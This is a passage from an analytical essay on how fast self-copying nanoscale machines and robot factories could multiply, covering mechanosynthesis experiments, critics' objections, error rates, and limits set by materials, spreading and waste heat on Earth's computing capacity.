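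Machines vary even more. The Merkle–Freitas assembler is about a thousand times slower than the line would suggest for its mass. A replicator that researchers built from LEGO parts is surprisingly fast, because it only has to join a few ready-made parts, whereas most organisms have to make theirs. Drexler's one-kilogram factory would copy itself in an hour, about 5,000 times faster than the 200 days or so that the line gives for a kilogram. Freitas and Merkle think nanoscale replicators could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as organisms of the same size, but would use more power for their volume. Drexler's factory would exceed even that range. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that nobody has established how copying time depends on mass in machines.

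### Robot factories and the limit for nanotechnology

Larger machines could also copy themselves, though more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on what might happen once AI can direct all physical work, puts the initial doubling time of robots and their factories at about a year. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which would take about 20 years at that rate, compared with less than six hours at a doubling time of 1,000 seconds.

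Forethought reaches its estimate of one year in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about half of their physical capital. If all that value took the form of new machines and buildings, the capital would double in about two years, and Forethought expects that AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and might do $240,000 worth of work in a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about a year or less.

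Both methods measure output in money, so they assume that a dollar of output can become a dollar of whatever the factories need next. That assumption may fail if a few machines are especially hard to make. An appendix to the note also gives a looser estimate of "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Forethought thinks that doubling times could fall to days or weeks once nanotechnology takes over from ordinary robots. It bases this limit on animal populations, which can double in days for fruit flies and in about six weeks for rats. It excludes bacteria as too simple because it wants replicators that can eventually build every machine in a modern economy. Freitas's replicator only has to build itself, which partly explains why his estimate is so much shorter. A network of devices that only copy themselves and compute would be closer to Freitas's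 case.

Forethought also extrapolates from how quickly various industries have cut their costs as production grew. It estimates that the Earth could support about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots. By that point, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on which industry's record applies. This range is too wide to provide much of a check on the estimate from animals.

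An online commenter, lorentz manifold, replied to Forethought with a method based on energy. For each component, the commenter divides the energy needed to make a kilogram of it by the power a kilogram of it can handle. The result is the time the component needs to produce its own mass, and a weighted average over all components gives the doubling time. For present-day industry, the commenter puts the energy at about 100 megajoules per kilogram and the power at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. These figures give a doubling time of between four months and three years, which roughly agrees with Forethought.

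The commenter doubts that nanoscale machines would double very fast, and argues that bacteria can mainly because they take in ready-made molecules such as amino acids, which lowers the energy they need to about one megajoule per kilogram. A machine that had to extract its materials from rock would not have this advantage. Duckweed, a floating plant, is a partial counterexample because it builds itself from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts. The commenter cites doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days for duckweed, which is slow compared with microbes but within Forethought's limit for nanotechnology.

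The energy method also applies to small devices. Freitas likewise assumes that the chemistry of a replicator that consumes living matter takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Building a copy of the one-cubic-micrometre reference device would therefore take 3 × 10⁻⁷ joules. With 23 picowatts of power, the device would need 3.6 hours, however fast its arms moved. With Freitas's upper limit of 1,000 picowatts, it would need five minutes.

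Freitas's own replicator is much smaller and would need about 1.7 picowatts to copy itself in 100 seconds. That is over two billion watts per cubic metre, slightly more than the top of the range he gives for nanomachine designs. Copying in 100 seconds therefore requires fast arms and either a very strong power supply or chemistry that uses less energy.

### What happens when one part is missing

All these estimates assume complete closure. Suppose instead that a machine makes 99 percent of itself and needs a control chip from outside for the last 1 percent. If a supplier delivers 1,000 chips a day, the population can grow by at most 1,000 machines a day, even if each machine could otherwise copy itself in 100 seconds. The population then grows linearly, and it could grow exponentially only if the supplier kept doubling its deliveries.

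Freitas and Merkle use the term *vitamin parts* for parts that a replicator needs but cannot make, by analogy with vitamin C in humans. Studies of manufacturing in space concluded that certain systems could reach 90 to 96 percent closure, with the rest coming from Earth. Even a replicator that can make all its parts can copy itself only as fast as it makes the slowest one.

Designers of large replicators usually list microchips first among the "vitamin parts" that must be imported, because a plant needs many tonnes of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. This is a serious problem for the argument about computing power, because robots that imported their chips could multiply their arms and motors, but their combined computing power would grow only as fast as chip plants could supply more chips.

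Freitas and Merkle argue that molecular manufacturing would avoid the problem. They estimate that a chip-making machine takes about 24 days to produce its own mass in chips, and this output does not include another chip-making machine. Drexler's robotic arm design has 4 million atoms and would place a million per second, so it could produce its own mass in about four seconds. A replicator with such arms could build its computer the same way it builds the rest of its body.

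How much a missing part slows growth also depends on how much of it each copy needs. By Freitas and Merkle's count, the Merkle–Freitas assembler has 203,908,873 atoms. Only the 60 atoms in its tool tips, 30 silicon and 30 tin, have to come from special molecules in the feedstock. A gram of silicon and about four grams of tin would be enough for nearly three tonnes of assemblers. A supplier could easily keep up with that for many doublings, but could also stop the growth by withholding a few grams. The assembler also gets its energy and instructions from outside, through the pressure pulses, so switching them off would stop it at once.

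### The cost of carrying a computer

A computer adds to the mass that a replicator has to copy. Beyond what is needed for control, it does nothing to speed up the copying. Suppose the copying machinery could build its own mass in a time T₀, and a share f of the device's total mass is computer. The copying time is then

**T = T₀ / (1 − f)**

If half of a device is computer, its machinery has twice as much to build as it would if it copied only itself, so copying takes twice as long. If nine-tenths is computer, copying takes ten times as long.

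Even a very simple computer can make up most of a small replicator. In Freitas's more detailed 1999 count, the two arms and their supports have about 16 million atoms, and the 4004-class computer described earlier has about 70 million. The whole device therefore has about 86 million atoms, compared with 70 million for the whole device in his 2000 paper. Copying the computer along with the arms takes more than five times as long as copying the arms alone.

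The effect on a growing population is much larger. In the time that machinery without computers would double 40 times, devices that are half computer double 20 times, and devices that are 5 percent computer double 38 times. Starting from the same mass, the second population ends up with about 26,000 times as much computing hardware, even though each device carries far less. The final amount of hardware is greatest when computers make up 1 / (40 × ln 2) of each device, or just under 4 percent. This best share gets smaller the longer the growth continues.

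A population that can change what it builds avoids most of this delay by copying first and making computers later. In an example from Freitas, an assembler that copies itself every 100 seconds would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ descendants after 48 generations, or 80 minutes. The assemblers would then switch to making artificial red blood cells of 18 billion atoms each, producing a trillion per minute. Freitas notes that the example ignores many complications, including how fast materials can reach the machines.

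Hall analyses when devices should switch from copying themselves to doing the final job. Another generation of copying halves the time the final job will take, so it is worth the delay as long as the job would otherwise take longer than two generations.

The replicators' final job can be to build a better replicator. Hall imagines a series of designs in which each is 5.8 times as complex as the one before and copies itself twice as fast. His 28-hour replicator would need about 100 hours to multiply and build the second design, which would need 50 hours to build the third. Because each step would take half as long as the last, the whole series would take at most about 200 hours, however many designs it contained. The doubling time would shrink as the population grew, so a slow first replicator would not guarantee slow growth later. This pattern would hold until materials, energy or instructions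 could no longer arrive fast enough, and the main delay would be in preparing the designs.

Copying does not require much computing power. Freitas and Merkle estimate that medical nanorobots would need between a thousand and a billion operations per second, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for a computer equivalent to a human brain. The replicators they surveyed, from software to organisms, need at most 100 to 10¹² bits of memory to describe themselves, while estimates based on one bit per synapse put human memory at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits. Freitas and Merkle conclude that early replicators would carry no AI unless their designers specifically wanted one. They also thought people would probably build replicators long before AI, which so far looks wrong.

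Designers of a replicator would therefore have to trade off copying speed against onboard computing power. The fastest replicators would carry only the small, weak computers needed for copying, or none if their instructions came from outside. A large amount of computing power would have to come from an enormous number of these computers, or from separate ones that the population built after it finished growing.

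## Whether self-copying nanoscale machines can be built

Bacteria show that a machine the size of these devices can copy itself. The dispute is about whether a replicator can be built from stiff materials such as diamond and work without water. The 100-second copying time and the reference device's 230,000 instructions per second are both based on such a machine.

### Drexler's case

Drexler argues that known physics allows these machines and that they could do more than cells can. A cell mostly relies on molecules drifting into place by chance. In a dry factory, conveyors would carry reactive molecules to the exact spot where they should bond. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) reports his estimate that one device could carry out about 100 million reactions per second if the conveyor moves at 10 centimetres per second and the molecules sit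 a nanometre apart. That is a hundred times the rate he gave for a robotic arm, and both rates are calculated rather than measured.

*Engines of Creation* has a section headed "universal assemblers", and many critics have attacked the idea of a machine that can make anything. Drexler replies that he never proposed one, and that the book says assemblers could not build everything that could exist. *Nanosystems* makes a narrower claim, about machines that would use fewer raw materials and make fewer products.

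The online essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that living things use only a small part of the available chemistry, so a proof that nothing better can exist would have to cover a huge range of machines that nobody has examined. This is a good reason to doubt claims that better machines are impossible, but it doesn't help anyone find a design that works.

Drexler's proposed route starts in water. Biological molecules would assemble themselves into a kind of 3D printer, with motors that move its head about a nanometre at a time in response to light. The head would uncover reactive sites on a surface, and dissolved building blocks would drift in and bind there. Such printers would build stiffer machines, which would build stiffer ones still, and designers would gradually do without the liquid. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, doubts that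 soft machines can lead to hard ones in this way. Drexler acknowledged in 2015 that he had not written much about the step from machines that work in liquid to machines that work without it.

### What mechanosynthesis requires

*Mechanosynthesis* means building a structure by mechanically positioning reactive molecules so that chosen bonds form. It needs a tip, a feedstock molecule for the tip to carry, a way to bring the two to the right spot, and a check that the right reaction happened. The hard part is releasing the molecule, because the tip holds it by a chemical bond that must break while the new bond to the structure holds.

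Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report doing this with pairs of carbon atoms. They work for CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among them. Their instrument is a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally holds a sharp tip just above a surface and maps the atoms by measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap. The team turned this arrangement upside down:

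1. The tip is a molecule that stands on a silicon surface on three legs. Its core is a diamond-like cage with a germanium atom at the top. The feedstock, a pair of carbon atoms, is bonded to the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it does not react too soon.
2. Above the tips hangs a flat-ended silicon chip, on which the team builds. Hydrogen covers its surface. Pulses of voltage knock off two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms at the chosen spot.
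3. Away from that spot, a higher voltage removes the iodine cap.
4. The team lines up the tip with the reactive atoms, turns the voltage off and brings the chip and tip together repeatedly, each time 50 trillionths of a metre closer. Eventually a carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom. As the chip draws back, the bond to the germanium breaks, and the free end of the carbon pair bends over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
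5. After each approach, the team takes an image. When the tip has lost its carbon, the image looks different. A fresh tip then photographs the result.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team also placed nine pairs in an X and added second pairs to earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The most complex structure, two such chains side by side, took four placements, with success rates from 84 to 97 percent. Multiplying those rates gives about a 70 percent chance of getting all four right.

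The outcome depends on small differences in chemistry. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same company's tests of the same kind of tip on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The tip delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The team then replaced the tip's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the cargo more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tip removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269°C) and all 100 at 77 kelvin. In one case, a loose silicon atom was left on the surface by mistake, and the team removed it with another tip. They call this a preliminary form of error correction.

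These experiments support only the first step of the premise that a machine could build its own parts. The successful carbon placements in Cowie and colleagues moved 654 atoms in total, whereas Freitas's replicator needs at least 70 million. The team also moves to a new tip after each one delivers a single pair of atoms, so the replicator would need at least 35 million tips, which chemists would have to make in advance. A self-sufficient machine would have to make or reload its own tips.

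The results also give little information about copying speed, because the paper reports success rates rather than times. If each placement took one minute, which is an assumption, a single microscope would need about 67 years to place 70 million atoms two at a time. Freitas assumes a million placements per second for each arm. Both papers are preprints from a company that hopes to sell the method and keeps its data private, so independent teams have not yet confirmed the numbers.

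### Sticky surfaces and thermal motion

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was Drexler's best-known critic. He argued that chemical reactions are too complicated for a mechanical arm to control, partly because atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. In the CBN experiments, the tip releases its carbon in most attempts, which is evidence against his argument for one reaction but doesn't show that the many reactions a replicator would need can be controlled.

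Stickiness also affects whole machines. Small parts have a lot of surface for their volume, so the weak attraction between nearby surfaces matters more than for large parts. In a cell, water helps keep parts from clumping. A designer could fix most parts of a dry machine in place with strong bonds, but an arm that has to move could still stick to a wall. CBN's work does not test this, because a full-size instrument does all the moving. Loaded tips could also stick to each other. According to early computer simulations, two tips carrying carbon pairs would fuse if they met, so a factory with millions of these tips would have to keep them apart or capped.

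Jones's book *Soft Machines* (2004) concentrates on another problem, which is that everything at this scale shakes. Molecules in water constantly knock small objects about, a movement called Brownian motion. Jones argues that designers should use it, as cells do, instead of trying to build miniature versions of ordinary machines. Drexler's reply is stiffness. The typical distance that heat moves a tip in any one direction is

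**σ = √(kT / κ)**

where kT is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature and κ is the stiffness of the tip and its support. At room temperature, a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre lets the tip wander by about 0.02 nanometres. That is a small fraction of the carbon pair's length, about 0.12 nanometres. If the support were a hundred times softer, the tip would wander by 0.2 nanometres and could easily react with the wrong atom.

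Thermal motion is therefore a serious problem for flexible machines but a manageable one for stiff machines, at least in theory. Drexler agrees about flexible machines, saying that his printer in solution would be accurate to about a nanometre but too flexible to position small molecules. Cold also helps, since by the same formula a tip at 4 kelvin shakes only about a ninth as much as at room temperature. All of CBN's carbon placements were made at 4 kelvin. The silicon removals at 77 kelvin, where a tip shakes about half as much as at room temperature, are more encouraging, but nobody has shown that either process works in a warm environment.

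### Whether a replicator needs enzymes and water

Smalley also argued that controlling a reaction takes something very much like an enzyme, and that enzymes need water. Enzymes are the proteins that speed up and direct reactions in cells. Critics with a background in biochemistry have since developed this into a broader argument that any practical replicator would turn out to be a kind of cell:

- A replicator has to pick useful molecules out of a mixture and turn them into parts and fuel.
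- To do so, it needs catalysts that change shape, because a shape change lets a catalyst grasp a molecule and use the energy of one reaction to drive another.
- Catalysts that change shape easily at ordinary temperatures are floppy, so they can't hold a molecule still enough for a rigid arm.
- The replicator therefore needs enzymes, along with water for them to work in and the machinery to make them. Once it has all this, the arms add nothing except the ability to make more arms.

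The argument is strongest against a replicator that builds copies from whatever material it finds. Such a machine would have to sort, clean and break down that material before any arm could use it. It would also have to bring the products into a vacuum without letting in stray gas, which could react with its exposed tips. A diamond shell would be hard for the machine to take apart when it needed to grow or divide. Proponents suggest a shell of folding panels, and *Nanosystems* includes a design for a molecular vacuum pump, but neither exists.

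However, a replicator may not need catalysts that change shape. CBN's tip has no enzyme or liquid around it. Cowie and colleagues calculate that the chip's movement supplies the energy the reaction needs to overcome its barriers, so a motor can also do the work that an enzyme does by changing shape. The microscope can also detect that a reaction has happened, which some critics thought a rigid arm could not do. Enzymes themselves don't always need water, since many also work in organic solvents.

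The remaining problem is supply. CBN's chemists make the tips and their cargo in ordinary laboratory glassware, and pumps maintain the vacuum. A free-living replicator would have to work without this outside help, which a factory can rely on. The biochemical argument is therefore more relevant to closure than to whether mechanosynthesis is possible.

### Slow progress and uncertain simulations

Forecasts of molecular nanotechnology have a poor record. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s, set out four steps: make mechanosynthesis work, use it to assemble complex structures, run many tips in parallel, and build a factory. It hoped to finish the first three by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

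Nearly all of its published work was theoretical. The exception was a project by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized Drexler's proposals before he joined. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images. Researchers working on silicon can usually repair a damaged probe tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse. Diamond is too hard for this, so they have to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. The team switched to silicon and mechanically flipped pairs of surface atoms.

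Simulations could not make up for the missing experiments. In one early study, a simulated germanium tip left its carbon pair on a diamond surface in only one of five runs. A more detailed study in 2006 found that the tip worked reliably, even at room temperature, but that a version with silicon in place of germanium worked only when cooled to 80 kelvin. The 2006 study took over 100,000 hours of processor time to test these two versions of one tip on one reaction. All such results depend on approximations, because the exact equations are too hard to solve for so many atoms.

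In the CBN papers, a simple calculation of bond strengths estimated that the carbon binds slightly more strongly to the tip than to the silicon, which suggests that the tip should usually pull the carbon back off. In the experiment, the tip usually left the carbon on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did predict the correct product. Simulation can help researchers explain and choose reactions, but they still have to test each one.

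In 2023, Moriarty could still say that nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. CBN's chains of carbon atoms are a start on such a structure, so the claim that the field is dead no longer holds. But CBN is still at the first step of the Collaboration's plan, and it is working on silicon instead of diamond.

AI might speed up development. In a comment on *If Drexler Is Wrong*, one reader points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made quick progress on a problem that many had thought much harder. AlphaFold's success is better evidence for Drexler's wet starting point than for diamond machines, because the program learned from a large store of known proteins, and no comparable record of mechanosynthetic reactions exists. Machine learning could also help sort images from microscopes and repair their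 tips, but people or robots would still have to prepare samples, run the experiments and find out why they failed.

Another reader thinks the argument may be circular. The first AI systems smarter than people will run on ordinary chips, and they may not be smart enough to design nanotechnology until someone builds many more chips for them. In that case, the world's computing power would have to grow a lot before anyone could build the replicators that were supposed to cause that growth.

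### Faults that nobody notices

Yudkowsky takes the danger of nanotechnology seriously and thinks that Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* are properly cautious, except for the assumption that a broken part fails immediately, visibly and without harming anything else. Yudkowsky compares this with software, where programmers control every bit but still need an immense amount of work to make the bits do what they want.

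A simple model shows why the assumption matters. Suppose that each working machine makes one copy per copying time, that a share q of the copies work, and that a share d of the existing machines break in the same period. The number of working machines then changes by a factor of

**1 + q − d**

If half the copies work and no machine breaks, the population grows by a factor of 1.5 each copying time, so it takes 1.7 copying times to double instead of one. Visible, harmless faults therefore only slow growth. Growth stops if machines break as often as they produce working copies.

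The value of q is very sensitive to the error rate. If a replicator needs 35 million placements and any wrong placement ruins it, an error rate of one in 100 million would leave about 70 percent of copies working. At one error in a million, fewer than one copy in a thousand trillion would work. CBN's failure rate for placing single pairs is about one in 15. Real machines would tolerate more errors than this model allows, since many errors would do no harm and designers could include spare parts, but they would still need far better placement or a very good way of finding and repairing mistakes.

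Hidden faults are worse than the model allows for. A slightly misshapen arm might go on working and build a fault into every copy, or a loose fragment might jam the machine next to it. Proponents point out that error-correcting codes can protect a replicator's instructions from accidental changes, but these codes would not catch a part built badly from correct instructions. CBN deals with this by taking an image after every approach, but a machine making a million placements per second could hardly do that. Checking finished parts would be quicker, but the checker would also need to be small, fast and reliable.

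### Other replicators

*If Drexler Is Wrong* argues that even if these objections are right and diamond machines are impossible, other replicators might have much the same effect. One suggestion is an engineered organism that grows like any other but builds large machines. DNA can hold about 215 petabytes per gram, which would be plenty for the plans. Another is a fully automatic factory that makes more factories. The essay cites an estimate that such factories could double in number about every five weeks, which would mean a millionfold increase in about two years.

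One of the essay's readers doubts that speed. A machine shop can make most of the parts for another machine shop, but this reader guesses that doing so would take about five years, even if someone else supplied the electronics, hard cutting materials and perhaps the bearings. Neither figure comes from a working system.

The reply is reasonable if the question is whether machines could one day replace human industry, but it supports the argument about computing less well. Robot factories would still depend on imported chips unless they could make their own. Another reader of the essay points out that living things offer no obvious way to make a fast processor. Someone could direct a swarm of engineered animals by radio from a conventional data centre, but the animals would add labour rather than computing power.

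Cells process information, and researchers have begun to use this. In a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler described small packages that could enter a cell, detect which genetic messages it was sending and release a chosen molecule in response, using existing methods of DNA-based computing. This kind of computing is good for controlling when a drug is released, but it is slower than switching a transistor because it depends on molecules finding and binding to each other.

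Existing systems support different premises of the argument, and none supports them all:

| What exists | What it supports | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | Copying and exponential growth | A fast, general-purpose computer |
| Carbon placement by Cowie and colleagues | The first step of building parts | Known speed, warmth, reusable tips |
| The DNA computer of Currin and colleagues | Computing by copying molecules | A complete computation, its own enzymes |
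| The LEGO replicator | Copying by a machine | The ability to make its own parts |
| The microrobots of 2025 | A programmable computer in a tiny robot | Any ability to copy itself |

### What each answer would do to the estimate

Critics argue that self-copying nanomachines are impossible in principle, that they are possible but far off, or that they can exist only within the limits of biology. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each affects a different part of the formula for usable capacity.

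If stiff, dry replicators are impossible, the starting number N₀ is zero, and so is the estimate for such machines, whatever copying speed it assumes. The evidence that they are impossible is thin. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, said it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines could exist, but Open Philanthropy notes that the Society's report discussed the subject on only two pages, which seem to deal mainly with Drexler's earlier assemblers. Open Philanthropy found no generally accepted proof either way. Most of the experts it interviewed thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials.

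If the machines are possible but remote, N₀ is zero today and the rest of the formula still applies. This case fits the present evidence best, since researchers can now place carbon atoms one pair at a time but have nothing close to a machine that copies itself. A delay would give people time to prepare, but it would not make the eventual growth much slower. Suppose the world's ordinary computing power doubled every year for the next 30 years. Replicators would then need 30 more doublings to overtake it than they would today. At Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds, those would take a little over eight hours, if heat and materials allowed.

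If replicators can exist only within biology's limits, they could still double quickly, since some bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. Their computing power would be reduced more. The human brain is the best computer that cells are known to build, though its cells don't divide as fast as those bacteria. The earlier estimate for a machine equivalent to the brain was 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over a brain's volume of about 1.3 litres, that is less than one operation per second per cubic micrometre, compared with 230,000 for the reference device.

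Once heat is the limit, computing capacity depends on the number of operations per joule. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it performs between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Drexler's machines would perform 10¹⁶. The comparison is rough, because an operation in a brain is not the same as an instruction in a processor, but it suggests that a heat-limited population of living computers would have between 200 and 20,000 times less capacity than Drexler's machines. The living computers would have between half and 50 times the capacity of 2026 AI chips using the same power.

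## Materials, energy and waste heat as limits on growth

Waste heat would probably limit the combined computing power of self-copying devices long before they ran out of materials. The Earth can lose only so much heat to space at a given temperature. The devices could use roughly 10¹⁶ watts in total without warming its surface by more than about 4°C. That would allow about 10³² instructions per second at the efficiency Drexler calculated for his mechanical computers, or about 10²⁸ at the efficiency of 2026 AI chips.

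In his 2000 paper, Freitas asks how quickly replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves. The need for each device to collect the right elements, and for the population to spread and keep finding room, would slow growth first. Waste heat becomes the main limit only when the population is already large, but it is the hardest limit to avoid.

### Scarce elements

A replicator can copy itself only as fast as it collects the element that is hardest to obtain. Living things face the same limit. In parts of the open ocean, for example, a lack of iron slows plankton growth.

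Freitas compared the composition of three published designs for nanoscale parts (a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear) with that of the Earth's crust and the human body, which he used as a stand-in for living matter. Sulfur makes up 4 to 8 percent of the parts by weight, but only 0.2 percent of the body and even less of the crust. A replicator with the highest sulfur content would therefore have to process about 41 kilograms of living matter to make one kilogram of copies. If its copying speed were limited by how fast it could collect material, copying would take 41 times as long, or about 70 minutes instead of 100 seconds. The factor could be as high as 26 for fluorine, 19 for nitrogen and 13 for phosphorus.

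These factors depend on the design. Freitas expects that designers could reduce the need for fluorine, nitrogen and phosphorus, and might avoid sulfur. The Merkle–Freitas assembler, which builds itself from acetylene, consists almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen.

Carbon is plentiful. Freitas estimates that living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it, coal at least ten times as much, and seawater more than 30 times as much. Rocks contain still more, but carbon makes up only about 0.03 percent of their weight. Rocks also offer almost no energy. Their natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while current nanomachine designs need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre.

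Living matter would be a good target for replicators because it supplies both carbon and energy. Asphalt does too, and its uniform composition would make it easier for a simple machine to digest. Freitas estimates that the world's roads contain about 3 × 10¹³ kilograms of asphalt. He considers the highest near-term risk to be replicators that eat one such material and travel on the vehicles that use it.

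### Spreading out

A population that starts in one place also has to reach its materials. Freitas estimates the minimum time to cover the Earth as

**time = √(4πR² / N) / v**

where R is the Earth's radius, N is the number of evenly spaced release sites and v is the speed at which the devices travel. He sets v at 10 metres per second, about the average speed of the wind. One site then needs about 30 days. Because the time falls with the square root of N, 10,000 sites need about six hours and a million sites about 40 minutes.

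A single accidental release would therefore take weeks to spread around the world, however fast the devices copied themselves. It would probably take longer, since winds do not blow steadily outwards from one point. But someone could speed up the spread by dropping devices from aircraft in many places, so spreading time limits a deliberate release much less than an accidental one.

### When only the edge can grow

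Devices in the middle of a colony eventually use up the material around them. After that, only devices near the edge can make copies, so growth is no longer exponential.

Suppose a colony forms a disc of radius R with m kilograms of devices per square metre, so that its total mass is M = πmR². In continuous exponential growth, the mass increases at a rate of M/τ, where τ is the copying time. For a disc, this means that the edge must move outwards at a speed of

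**dR/dt = R / (2τ)**

The larger the colony, the faster its edge has to move. If the devices can travel no faster than v, the edge can't keep up once R exceeds 2vτ. With a copying time of 100 seconds and a wind of 10 metres per second, that happens at a radius of two kilometres. From then on, the edge advances at the constant speed v. After a further time t that is long enough for the starting radius not to matter, the radius is about vt and the mass is

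**M ≈ πm(vt)²**

This is quadratic growth. Twice the time gives four times the mass.

A ball of radius R and density ρ has mass (4/3)πρR³. For this mass to grow exponentially with time constant τ, the surface must move outwards at R/(3τ). If the surface can move no faster than v, exponential growth becomes impossible when R exceeds 3vτ. After that, the mass is about (4/3)πρ(vt)³, so growth is cubic and doubling the time multiplies the mass by eight.

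Devices that can't move stop multiplying exponentially almost immediately. In a solid ball of devices, each one micrometre wide, only the outermost layer has room to build. If each copy takes 100 seconds, the surface advances by 10 nanometres per second, about ten times as fast as a fingernail grows. After a year, the ball would have a radius of about 30 centimetres, whereas unrestricted devices with the same copying time could in theory consume the biosphere in hours.

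Freitas and Merkle describe the same effect in a layout of square factories that stand side by side. After n rounds of copying, there are 2n² − 6n + 8 factories. This matches doubling from the second round to the fourth, when there are 16 factories. By the twentieth round, there are 688, compared with about a million if the number had kept doubling.

A population can delay this change by starting new colonies far from the old ones, since each new colony can grow exponentially until it becomes crowded. Devices that drift on the wind would spread this way automatically. Crowding is therefore a much tighter limit on factories and solid blocks than on free-floating replicators, but it limits every population once the colonies meet and fill the Earth.

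### The heat of construction

Building a diamond-like part means breaking the bonds in the feedstock and forming new ones. Forming bonds releases energy, which becomes heat unless the machine captures it as useful work. Drexler estimates that a machine not specially designed to save energy would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product, and Freitas uses the same figure. This is about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per atom, close to the energy of a strong carbon bond. Plants take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they turn into living matter, so the estimate is not obviously wrong.

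Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Nearly every step would have to be reversible, so that the machine recovered almost all the energy it put in. In 2000, Freitas knew of no design that could do this. Factories with prepared feedstock fall in between. Freitas reports a worked example of Drexler's in which making diamond-like material from hydrocarbons and oxygen releases 17 megajoules per kilogram, and assembling finished parts into larger products takes about 13.

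To find out how much heat the Earth could get rid of, Freitas sets the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

**P + P_sun = 4πR² · ε · σ · T⁴**

P is the heat from the devices and P_sun is the heat from sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The right-hand side is the heat that a surface radiates to space. T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Freitas uses 0.97, the value for carbon black. With these numbers,

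**P = 2.8 × 10⁷ · T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts**

If there are no devices, the temperature comes out at 281 kelvin, or 8°C.

Freitas applies the formula to replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds, with the surface allowed to warm to 300 kelvin (27°C). Under that limit, they can give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts in total. If each kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules every 100 seconds, or a million watts, the population reaches the limit at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of a percent of the mass of all living things.

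From then on, the population can build only about 500 million kilograms of copies per second, however large it is. The next doubling still takes about 100 seconds, but each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas estimates that the last 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. He puts the time at about 20 months if the devices were to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, an amount he chose because it was close to what climate monitoring could detect immediately.

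Neither time is very reliable. The 20 months covers only the final doubling, so by the rule Freitas uses for the first case, the whole heat-limited stage would take about 40 months. But he also counts 100 megajoules for each of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, although he says elsewhere that its carbon would be enough for only about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of devices. Building that much would take about a month at 300 kelvin and five months at 4°C of warming. If building the machines took only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, all these times would be a thousand times shorter, and heat would hardly slow construction.

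### The thermal ceiling on computing

Finished devices also give off heat when they compute. Freitas's formula gives the total power allowed at a given surface temperature. Multiplying that power by the number of instructions per joule gives the thermal limit on the Earth's computing, which his paper does not calculate. If the surface warmed by 4°C to 285 kelvin, the formula would allow about 10¹⁶ watts.

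| Surface temperature | Heat allowed | Instructions per second at Drexler's efficiency | Operations per second at the efficiency of 2026 AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 10¹⁶ W | 10³² | 10²⁸ |
| 300 K (27°C) | 5 × 10¹⁶ W | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 373 K (100°C) | 4 × 10¹⁷ W | 4 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

The choice of temperature affects total computing power less than the efficiency of the computers does. Letting the machines heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water would increase computing power by a factor of only about 40, while the two efficiencies differ by a factor of 10,000. Nobody has shown either efficiency in a device a micrometre across.

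The reference device of one cubic micrometre uses 23 picowatts, so about 4 × 10²⁶ of them would use up the 10¹⁶ watts. That is nearly one device for every square micrometre of the Earth's surface. Their total mass would be about 1.3 × 10¹² kilograms, roughly a thousandth of the mass of carbon in living things. The asphalt in the world's roads could supply more than ten times the material needed, so heat would limit the population before materials did.

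Building the devices would not add much delay in reaching the computing ceiling either. The long times in Freitas's paper are for converting the whole biosphere, and the ceiling requires far less mass. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, 10¹⁶ watts is enough to build 100 million kilograms of devices per second, so the population could reach 1.3 × 10¹² kilograms in under four hours of heat-limited growth. Spreading from a single site would take much longer.

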